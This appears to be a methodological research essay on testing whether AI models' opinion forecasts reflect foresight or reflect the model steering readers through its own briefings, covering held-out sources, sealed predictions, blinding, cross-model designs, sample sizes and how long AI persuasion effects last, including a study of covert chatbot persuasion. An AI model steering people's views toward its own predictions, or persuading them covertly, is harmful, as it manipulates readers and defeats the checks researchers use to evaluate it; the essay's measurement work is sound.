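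These figures probably exceed the effect of a typical overview, since search engines don't normally instruct their models to omit one side. Participants also could not click on the results, and most finished the study in under five minutes. The two summaries still left attitudes 0.77 points apart, even though everyone's page contained the same facts. Researchers who want to use search as a held-out source should remove the summaries, because moving them lower on the page may not be enough.

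Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, show that removing AI overviews from people's search results is practical. They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a Chrome extension, which deleted every overview for one group and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of that group noticed no change or weren't sure. Google tried to show an overview on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.61 times when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 times when they saw it. So overviews also replace some of the human-written text that people would otherwise have read.

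### Web pages that models have written

Deleting the summaries helps less if models also wrote the pages below them. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled over 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%.

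*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that a detection tool flagged only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026 for significant signs of AI authorship. The study used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of their two detection tools. Visokay and colleagues combined both tools, corrected for their errors and left out very short pages. Those choices may explain much of the threefold gap between the estimates, but its size is a reason not to treat either figure as exact.

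The two studies agree much better about where AI text is rare. Visokay and colleagues found it on about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites, compared with 29.5% on .com sites, while Bestvater and colleagues found about 1% and 10%, respectively. AI text was also less common on the most heavily linked sites (11.6%) than on the least connected (27.5%). A librarian who draws on government and university pages will therefore collect far less of it than a participant who follows whatever links appear. Asking a chatbot to find sources does not avoid the problem. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detector classified about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated.

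AI-written text is most common on new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages from after ChatGPT's release, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that about half of new online articles are mainly AI-generated. New pages can contain information that was not available when the predictor was trained, but they are also the most likely to have been written by a model, possibly another copy of the predictor.

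The solution is to look for new facts instead of new articles. Passenger counts, court rulings, trial results and transcripts of testimony come from events outside any model. If a model drafted the press release about the trial line, its wording might slant the story, but participants can read the passenger counts themselves.

### Why another company's model is a weak substitute

Researchers could have a different company's model supply the information. This would technically meet the definition, since the predictor would have neither written nor selected any of it. But companies train their models on much of the same text and often refine them in similar ways, so a gap or slant in that text could affect both the predictor's forecast and the other model's briefing.

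*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of test results and 60% on another. Both rates were roughly double the baseline or higher. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than weak ones did, so better models may be even less useful as independent sources for one another.

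Spiro's result looks stronger but is harder to interpret. The three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so some of the 0.77 must come from the shared outcomes. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias about the world.

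Neither study measured influence on readers, but the six models in DeliberationBench hardly differed in how they changed people's opinions. If a model predicts 70%, and readers end up at 50% after a human-written briefing and 64% after one from a rival company's model, the forecast misses by 20 points when scored against the first group but only 6 against the second. A group that reads the rival's briefing is still worth including if the budget allows, because a large difference from the predictor's own readers would show that it matters who writes the briefing.

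### Fixed files and free search

The main drawback of letting people search for themselves is that they read different things, so a wrong forecast may reflect what they happened to find. Suppose endorsement of the tram is 50% among people who find a critical audit of its costs and 70% among people who don't, and the audit is the only cause of the difference. A model that estimates this effect correctly and assumes half the participants will find the audit will predict 60% endorsement. If the audit makes the front page that week and 80% find it, endorsement will be 54%, and the forecast will be off by 6 points. Spreading the searches over several months would help, but recruiting more people that week would not, because they would all see the same front page.

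When every participant gets the same fixed file of articles, researchers can separate the two kinds of error. The model seals one forecast based on a general description of the file, then reads the file and seals another. If the forecasts are 60% and 55% and actual endorsement is 54%, most of the first forecast's error came from not knowing what the file would contain. The second forecast does not meet the strictest level of separation, but the model still has no influence over what participants read.

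A file's weakness is that its compiler made every choice, so a file by someone else might produce a different outcome. As with human briefings, researchers need several files by people who worked separately. Live experts fall in between. Everyone in the room hears the same answers, which nobody could have read in advance. But the answers depend on what the participants ask, and an expert may have prepared with a chatbot.

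Free search is closer to how people inform themselves outside experiments, but it also makes it easier for them to confirm what they already think. Xu, Dash and colleagues point out that the words people search for often reflect their existing views. Someone who types "tram waste of money" will read different pages from someone who types "tram benefits". If searching doesn't change most people's views, an accurate forecast of those views is little evidence of foresight. Fixed files are therefore probably the better main test, with free search as a check on whether the result holds when people choose their own reading.

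### Logging what people read

Agarwal and Sen's extension also recorded which results people saw, what they clicked, how far they scrolled and how long they stayed. Researchers can use a record like this to count how many participants found the audit and to check whether any of them opened a chatbot halfway through. It doesn't capture anything people read on their phones, and participants have to agree to the tracking.

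Using the log to correct the result can be misleading. Suppose half the participants begin as supporters of the tram and half as sceptics. At the end, 80% of the supporters and 30% of the sceptics endorse it, so overall endorsement is 55%. Suppose also that the audit changes nobody's mind, but 80% of the sceptics look it up and only 20% of the supporters do.

| | Share of all participants | Endorse the tram |
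|---|---|---|
| Read the audit | 50% | 40% |
| Did not read it | 50% | 70% |

The audit appears to have lowered support for the tram by 30 points, although it had no effect. A researcher who tries to remove its influence by looking only at people who did not read it will report 70% support. A forecast of 70% would then look perfect despite being 15 points too high.

Here, comparing supporters with supporters and sceptics with sceptics would solve the problem. In practice, people also differ in patience, interest and trust, which a survey may not capture. A questionnaire given before the search also cannot correct for opinions that change during it. For example, the first article might make someone less keen on the tram, so they go looking for the audit.

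*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the same point about experiments with chatbots. Random assignment identifies the effect of being in a condition, but not the effect of what people encountered there. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll may both be assigned a chatbot instructed to be uncivil, and then have very different conversations with it. For the same reason, researchers should report how many participants consulted a chatbot during a search experiment, but keep those participants in the analysis.

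Researchers can measure the audit's effect by randomly varying who is likely to see it. The extension could put the audit at the top of the results for half the participants. If this raises the share who read it from 40% to 70% and lowers endorsement from 55% to 52%, then reading the audit lowers endorsement by 10 percentage points (3/0.3) among those who read it only because of its position. The calculation assumes that seeing the headline has no effect on people who don't click, which is doubtful given the experiment with summaries.

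Researchers can also use the log to build a better file. They let one group search freely, collect the pages its members read most, remove those that a detector flags as AI-generated, and give the rest to a new group chosen at random. The file then resembles what people find for themselves rather than what a librarian would select, and everyone in the second group starts from the same pages.

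## Combining the designs in one experiment

Each design addresses only some of the routes by which a prediction can affect the outcome. For example, a file of held-out articles keeps the model's wording away from participants, but a moderator can still accidentally reveal the forecast, and an analyst can still pick a favourable cut-off. The table shows whether each design closes a route, measures the influence that passes through it, or leaves it open.

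| Design | People see the prediction | Author's name | Briefing's content | Researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed predictions | Closes | Open | Open | Closes |
| Blinding | Closes | Closes | Open | Partly closes |
| Randomly assigned author labels | Open | Measures | Open | Open |
| Human-written briefings | Open | Open | Measures | Open |
| Opposing briefings | Open | Open | Measures | Open |
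| Held-out source | Open | Open | Closes | Open |
| Random prediction given to the writer | Open | Closes | Measures | Open |
| Every model predicts and writes | Open | Open | Measures | Open |
| Later survey after disclosure | Open | Measures | Measures | Open |

Sealing and blinding cost little and together deal with everything except the briefing's content, so most of the money in a full experiment goes on content. Opposing briefings differ slightly from the other designs in that column because they measure how far any text can move people (the briefing spread) rather than how far this model's text moved them.

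The table omits a good forecasting record because it closes none of the routes. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass much stricter tests than this. In some of its examples, perfectly calibrated predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes.

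### A full protocol

1. Researchers survey a random sample on a set of proposals, which provides the no-change forecast.
2. Each model seals separate forecasts for people who will read a journalist's briefing, read opposing cases, or search the web. It also forecasts what each group will endorse four weeks later.
3. Human writers, models and opposing advocates write briefings to a common word limit without seeing any forecast. A fact-checker who does not know the authors corrects every text.
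4. The researchers randomly assign each participant to a model's briefing, a human briefing, a pair of opposing briefings, or a web search with the AI summaries removed. Every briefing carries the same sentence about its origin.
5. Participants say what they endorse and then guess who wrote the text.
6. Four weeks later, they answer the same questions. The researchers then tell them who wrote what, give them a briefing by the other kind of author, and ask again.
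7. Analysts who know the groups only by letter calculate the results. The researchers then open all the forecasts and score each one against the group it describes.

If participants also meet to discuss the proposals, everyone at a table should have the same kind of information. Otherwise, readers of the human briefing will hear the model's arguments from their neighbours.

The follow-up asks people for their views twice because an opinion can fade on its own or change in response to another account. Here is a hypothetical result for a proposal on which the model predicted 70%.

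| First briefing | Second briefing | Same day | Four weeks later | After second briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's | Human | 66% | 58% | 53% |
| Human | Model's | 50% | 49% | 52% |
| Human | Another human's | 50% | 49% | 50% |

The 16-point gap between the top two rows shrinks to 9 points with time, and to 1 point once both groups have read both texts, so little of the movement towards the forecast remains. If both groups had finished at 65% instead, most people who knew both accounts would have sided with the model's account. The human briefing might then have left out something important, or the model might have argued better, and someone would have to compare the texts to find out which.

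The group in the bottom row is the only one that hasn't read the model's text by the end of the experiment, so it is the only one researchers can fairly use to score a forecast of people's final views.

The researchers should reveal the texts' authors to half the participants before the last question and to the rest after it. If everyone learned this beforehand, the drop from 58% to 53% could come from distrust of AI rather than the arguments in the human briefing.

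### Every model predicts and every model writes

With two models, A and B, researchers can score each model's forecasts among readers of A's briefings and among readers of B's briefings. Suppose these are the average errors over many proposals, in percentage points.

| | A's briefings | B's briefings |
|---|---|---|
| A's predictions | 4 | 12 |
| B's predictions | 11 | 5 |

A does 8 points better under its own briefings (12 − 4), and B does 6 points better under its own (11 − 5). The average own-briefing advantage is:

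(12 + 11 − 4 − 5) / 2 = 7

Either model's figure alone could be misleading. A might predict less accurately among B's readers because B's briefings have unpredictable effects. Averaging the two figures removes this problem. Suppose each error is the sum of a term for the predictor's skill and a term for how hard the briefing's effect is to predict, minus an advantage d when the same model wrote the briefing and made the prediction. In the average, each skill term and each difficulty term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only d remains.

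The extra comparisons add very little work, because forecasts take little compute and the same readers can be used to score every predictor. Six models need six groups of readers and give 36 combinations of predictor and writer. The advantage of having the same model predict and write is the average error when predictor and writer differ, minus the average error when they are the same.

Sampling noise inflates small errors more than large ones, so the 7 points would probably be an underestimate. Squared errors avoid this if the groups are the same size, since noise adds the same amount to every cell on average.

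A model may predict the effect of its own briefing better than that of a journalist's without steering people's views toward its prediction. When asked to forecast the effect of a journalist's briefing, it may base its forecast on a briefing much like the one it would write, which would make its forecasts more accurate when it is the writer. Giving the writer a randomly chosen prediction, as described earlier, can distinguish this effect from steering.

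The calculation fails completely if both models steer readers in the same direction. For example, both might predict 70% and write briefings that bring readers to 66%, while people who read human briefings reach 50%.

| | A's briefings | B's briefings | Human briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's predictions | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| B's predictions | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The own-briefing advantage is (4 + 4 − 4 − 4)/2 = 0, although both models' briefings hide 16 points of error that show up only in the human column. This is a realistic risk because the six models in DeliberationBench hardly differed in how they moved opinion.

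With the human column, we can also divide the influence into shared and individual parts. In the first example, suppose A's predictions miss by 13 points among readers of human briefings and B's miss by 12. Compared with human briefings, each model's own briefings reduce its error by an average of 8 points (9 for A and 7 for B), while the other model's briefings reduce it by 1 point. So 1 point of the improvement is common to both models' writing, and the other 7 are specific to a model's own text.

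The cancelling no longer works in the human column, because the human writers have no row of their own. Human briefings may have less predictable effects, and forecasts by people who write no briefings can check this. If these forecasters miss by 2 points in the human column and 14 in the models' columns, human briefings are evidently not harder to predict in general.

The no-change forecast should have a row too, because it can be hard to beat. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on experiments with climate messages. Their predicted effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a little over 4 points for regressions on people's demographics. Those regressions apparently left out which message a person had read, so they amounted to predicting almost no effect.

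### How many readers and how many briefings

Suppose the researchers want to detect a 5-point difference between the model's readers and the human writers' readers when about half of each group endorses the proposal. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, and each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split.

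This formula treats every reader as independent, but people who read the same briefing share its strengths and omissions. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in answers that lies between briefings, as opposed to between readers of the same one. With m readers per briefing, researchers have to multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

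With 100 readers per briefing and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so each group needs about 4,700 people instead of 1,570. The required group size falls quickly with fewer readers per briefing.

| Readers per briefing | Design effect | Readers per group | Briefings per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1,900 | 186 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 2,200 | 109 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 3,100 | 63 |
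| 100 | 2.98 | 4,700 | 47 |
| 500 | 10.98 | 17,200 | 35 |

Going from 100 readers per briefing to 500 requires 12,500 more people per group and reduces the number of briefings by only 12. Each group also needs a minimum number of briefings, no matter how many readers are recruited. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units*, the plan for a hospital trial, calculates this minimum with a rule from Hemming and colleagues, which multiplies the simple sample size by the intraclass correlation. Here that is 1,570 × 0.02, or 31.4, so each group needs at least 32 briefings. *Power contours* (2019) makes the same point about psychology experiments, where the number of different stimuli limits statistical power even with infinitely many participants. With only ten briefings per group, the chance of detecting the 5-point difference would stay at about a third, however many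 people read them.

Leaving the variation between briefings out of the analysis is worse than having too few briefings. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that if the analysis does not treat stimuli as a random sample, the rate of false positives can approach 100% as participants are added. Suppose 1,000 people read one briefing by a human, another 1,000 read one by the model, and human and model briefings have the same effect on average. If the correlation between responses to the same briefing is 0.02, an analysis that treats readers as independent would find a significant difference about two thirds of the time. With 10,000 readers for each briefing, it would find one almost 90% of the time.

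The correlation of 0.02 is a guess. It implies that endorsement varies between briefings by the same kind of author with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The 4 points assumed earlier would mean a correlation of 0.0064, and 2,600 readers per group would then be enough with 100 readers per briefing. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* reports that correlations within teaching programmes and clinical sites typically lie between 0.01 and 0.10, but students who share a teacher are a poor comparison for strangers who read the same two-page briefing. A pilot with a dozen briefings would give a better estimate.

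Surveying readers before the briefing reduces the number of readers needed but not the minimum number of briefings. If their first answers correlate at 0.7 with their final ones, adjusting for the first answers cuts the number of readers from 1,570 to about 800. Differences between briefings then make up a larger share of the remaining variation, and the minimum is still 32 briefings.

Three writers on each of 16 proposals would provide 48 human briefings, whereas nobody is likely to commission 47 on one proposal. Each participant can also read about several proposals. In the persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues, each person read four of 800 paragraphs plus an off-topic one, and each of the 800 had about 40 readers. Four groups of 4,700 readings would total 18,800, which 3,760 people could provide by reading five briefings each.

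When researchers average over proposals, they have to count each shift as positive if it goes towards the forecast. Otherwise a briefing that raises support for one proposal will cancel out a briefing that lowers support for another. To avoid the noise problem described earlier, they also need to use half of the human briefings to decide which direction leads towards the forecast and the other half to measure the shift.

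### Using each group as the other's control

A public body that organises a deliberative poll may refuse to include a control group that doesn't deliberate. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* by randomising the order of topics.

In March 2002, 133 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns met for a weekend to discuss whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers randomly assigned participants to 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone answered a survey by telephone beforehand, then again after the first session and at the end.

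By the middle survey, each half had discussed only one issue, so it served as a control group for the other half's issue. The table gives the change in attitudes since the telephone survey, on scales from −1 to 1. Positive numbers mean a move towards voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing and away from local control, or a move away from airport expansion.

| | Discussed revenue sharing first | Discussed the airport first |
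|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | 0.313 | −0.012 |
| Airport | 0.085 | 0.168 |

Almost all the early change on revenue sharing came from the session. The groups that had discussed only the airport had received the same briefing materials and had weeks to talk to friends and family, yet their views on revenue sharing had not moved. After these groups discussed revenue sharing in the afternoon, their views moved by 0.318 and nearly caught up with those of the other groups. Knowledge followed the same pattern, with correct answers about revenue sharing rising by 40 percentage points among those who had discussed it and by 6 among those who had not.

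On the airport, both halves had shifted before the middle survey, and the difference between them was not significant. Farrar and colleagues attributed this to familiarity, since the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing seven times. In the published version of the paper, they add that across seven deliberative polls, participants' prior knowledge correlated at −0.61 with the average change in opinion.

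The study had only sixteen discussion groups, but the revenue-sharing result is large enough to hold even if the true uncertainty was 50% larger than the standard errors indicate. The airport result is much less certain. The 95% interval for the effect of the session runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.27, so a considerable effect is still possible.

The same arrangement works for briefing authorship. Half the participants read a model's briefing on the first topic and a human-written one on the second, and the other half get the reverse. Everyone reads about both topics, so the organisers can still publish the result as the public's considered view. As Farrar and colleagues point out, giving people substantially different experiences normally leaves fewer participants for estimating that view. But the organisers would still have to decide whether to count views formed with the model's briefing.

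### How long the changes last

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, found that nearly all experiments measured opinions immediately after exposure. It lists only a few follow-ups, at intervals such as ten days, five weeks and two months.

The best evidence on political opinions suggests that persuasive effects fade substantially. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect, so the AI's influence did not fade faster than people's.

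Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that more of the effect survived, though over a slightly shorter period. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that effect (0.101 standard deviations) remained three weeks later.

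Two studies found that the effects of talking with an AI did not fade over two weeks, but neither measured views on a policy. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, among 400 participants, a conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility by 0.187 points relative to a control group, and that the difference was the same 14 days later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a slightly larger effect on moral judgments after two weeks than immediately. This is weak evidence that such effects grow, because the study had only about 50 participants and the later result had a p-value of 0.043 after the removal of two outliers.

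If between 36% and 60% of a 16-point gap remains after three or four weeks, the difference at follow-up will be about 6 to 10 points. Detecting a 5-point difference that has shrunk to 2 points takes more than six times as many readers, so the follow-up can give only a rough estimate of small effects. People also forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so fading alone doesn't show that the reasons were bad. The protocol therefore gives participants another briefing in the follow-up instead of relying on time alone.

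Discussion may reduce the differences sooner. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected with an AI's guidance before a group discussion, some did a fixed reflection exercise, and some did neither. Before the discussion, 30.1% of the AI group had changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of the fixed-exercise group and 17.4% of those who did neither. After the discussion, the average change since the start was almost the same in all three groups (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale). These averages don't show the direction of change, so the groups could still have ended up with different views. A poll that includes discussion should measure opinions before and after it.

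Velez and colleagues' main experiment tested repeated influence in ordinary use. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the repeated arguments was building up, and 40% of the users never encountered an argument about basic income. A briefing experiment resembles the single conversation because everyone is asked to read the text. Its results apply to people who sit down to read a model's briefing and would greatly overstate the effect of passing remarks.

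### What researchers have tried so far

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have combined sealed predictions of considered endorsement with random assignment of who wrote the briefing, though several have used part of this design.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to the combined design in how they vary authorship. They randomly matched people with a human or an AI persuader without saying which, used many persuaders, treated those persuaders as a random sample in the analysis, and contacted people again months later. But the persuaders argued for one side, and no model forecast the results, though adding sealed forecasts would have taken very little extra work. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared models' influence with that of deliberative polls. It also had no forecasts, and it did not randomly assign people to a model or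 a poll.

Among the forecasting studies, the Baltimore survey had sealed predictions but no briefing. Jang et al. and Zhu et al. compared simulations with deliberations whose results were already public, and the human participants in those deliberations read nothing written by the model.

### What to keep on a small budget

Every experiment should seal the forecasts, record the no-change forecast, and give every briefing the same neutral description, because these steps add almost no work. Having several models forecast also adds very little, even if only one of them writes the briefings.

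Researchers who can afford only one group of participants should give it human briefings. This lets them measure the foresight error directly, though not the model's influence. If the group read only the model's briefing, researchers could measure neither, however large the group was.

If the budget covers two groups, the second should read the model's briefings. Five briefings of each kind, with 100 readers each, would require 1,000 people. At an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the experiment would usually detect a 16-point gap but not a 5-point one. If the budget allows more briefings, they should cover more proposals, since one accurate forecast may be luck.

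The web search group is the easiest to drop, because its results depend heavily on that week's news. Opposing briefings can go next, then briefings by a second model. A short follow-up survey is more worth keeping than any of these three, since the participants are already recruited and a few questions cost little.

Zhu and colleagues suggest using simulations to decide which treatments are worth testing on people. In this kind of experiment, that would let the predictor influence which proposals its forecasts are scored on. Drawing the proposals at random from a published list avoids this and requires no more resources.
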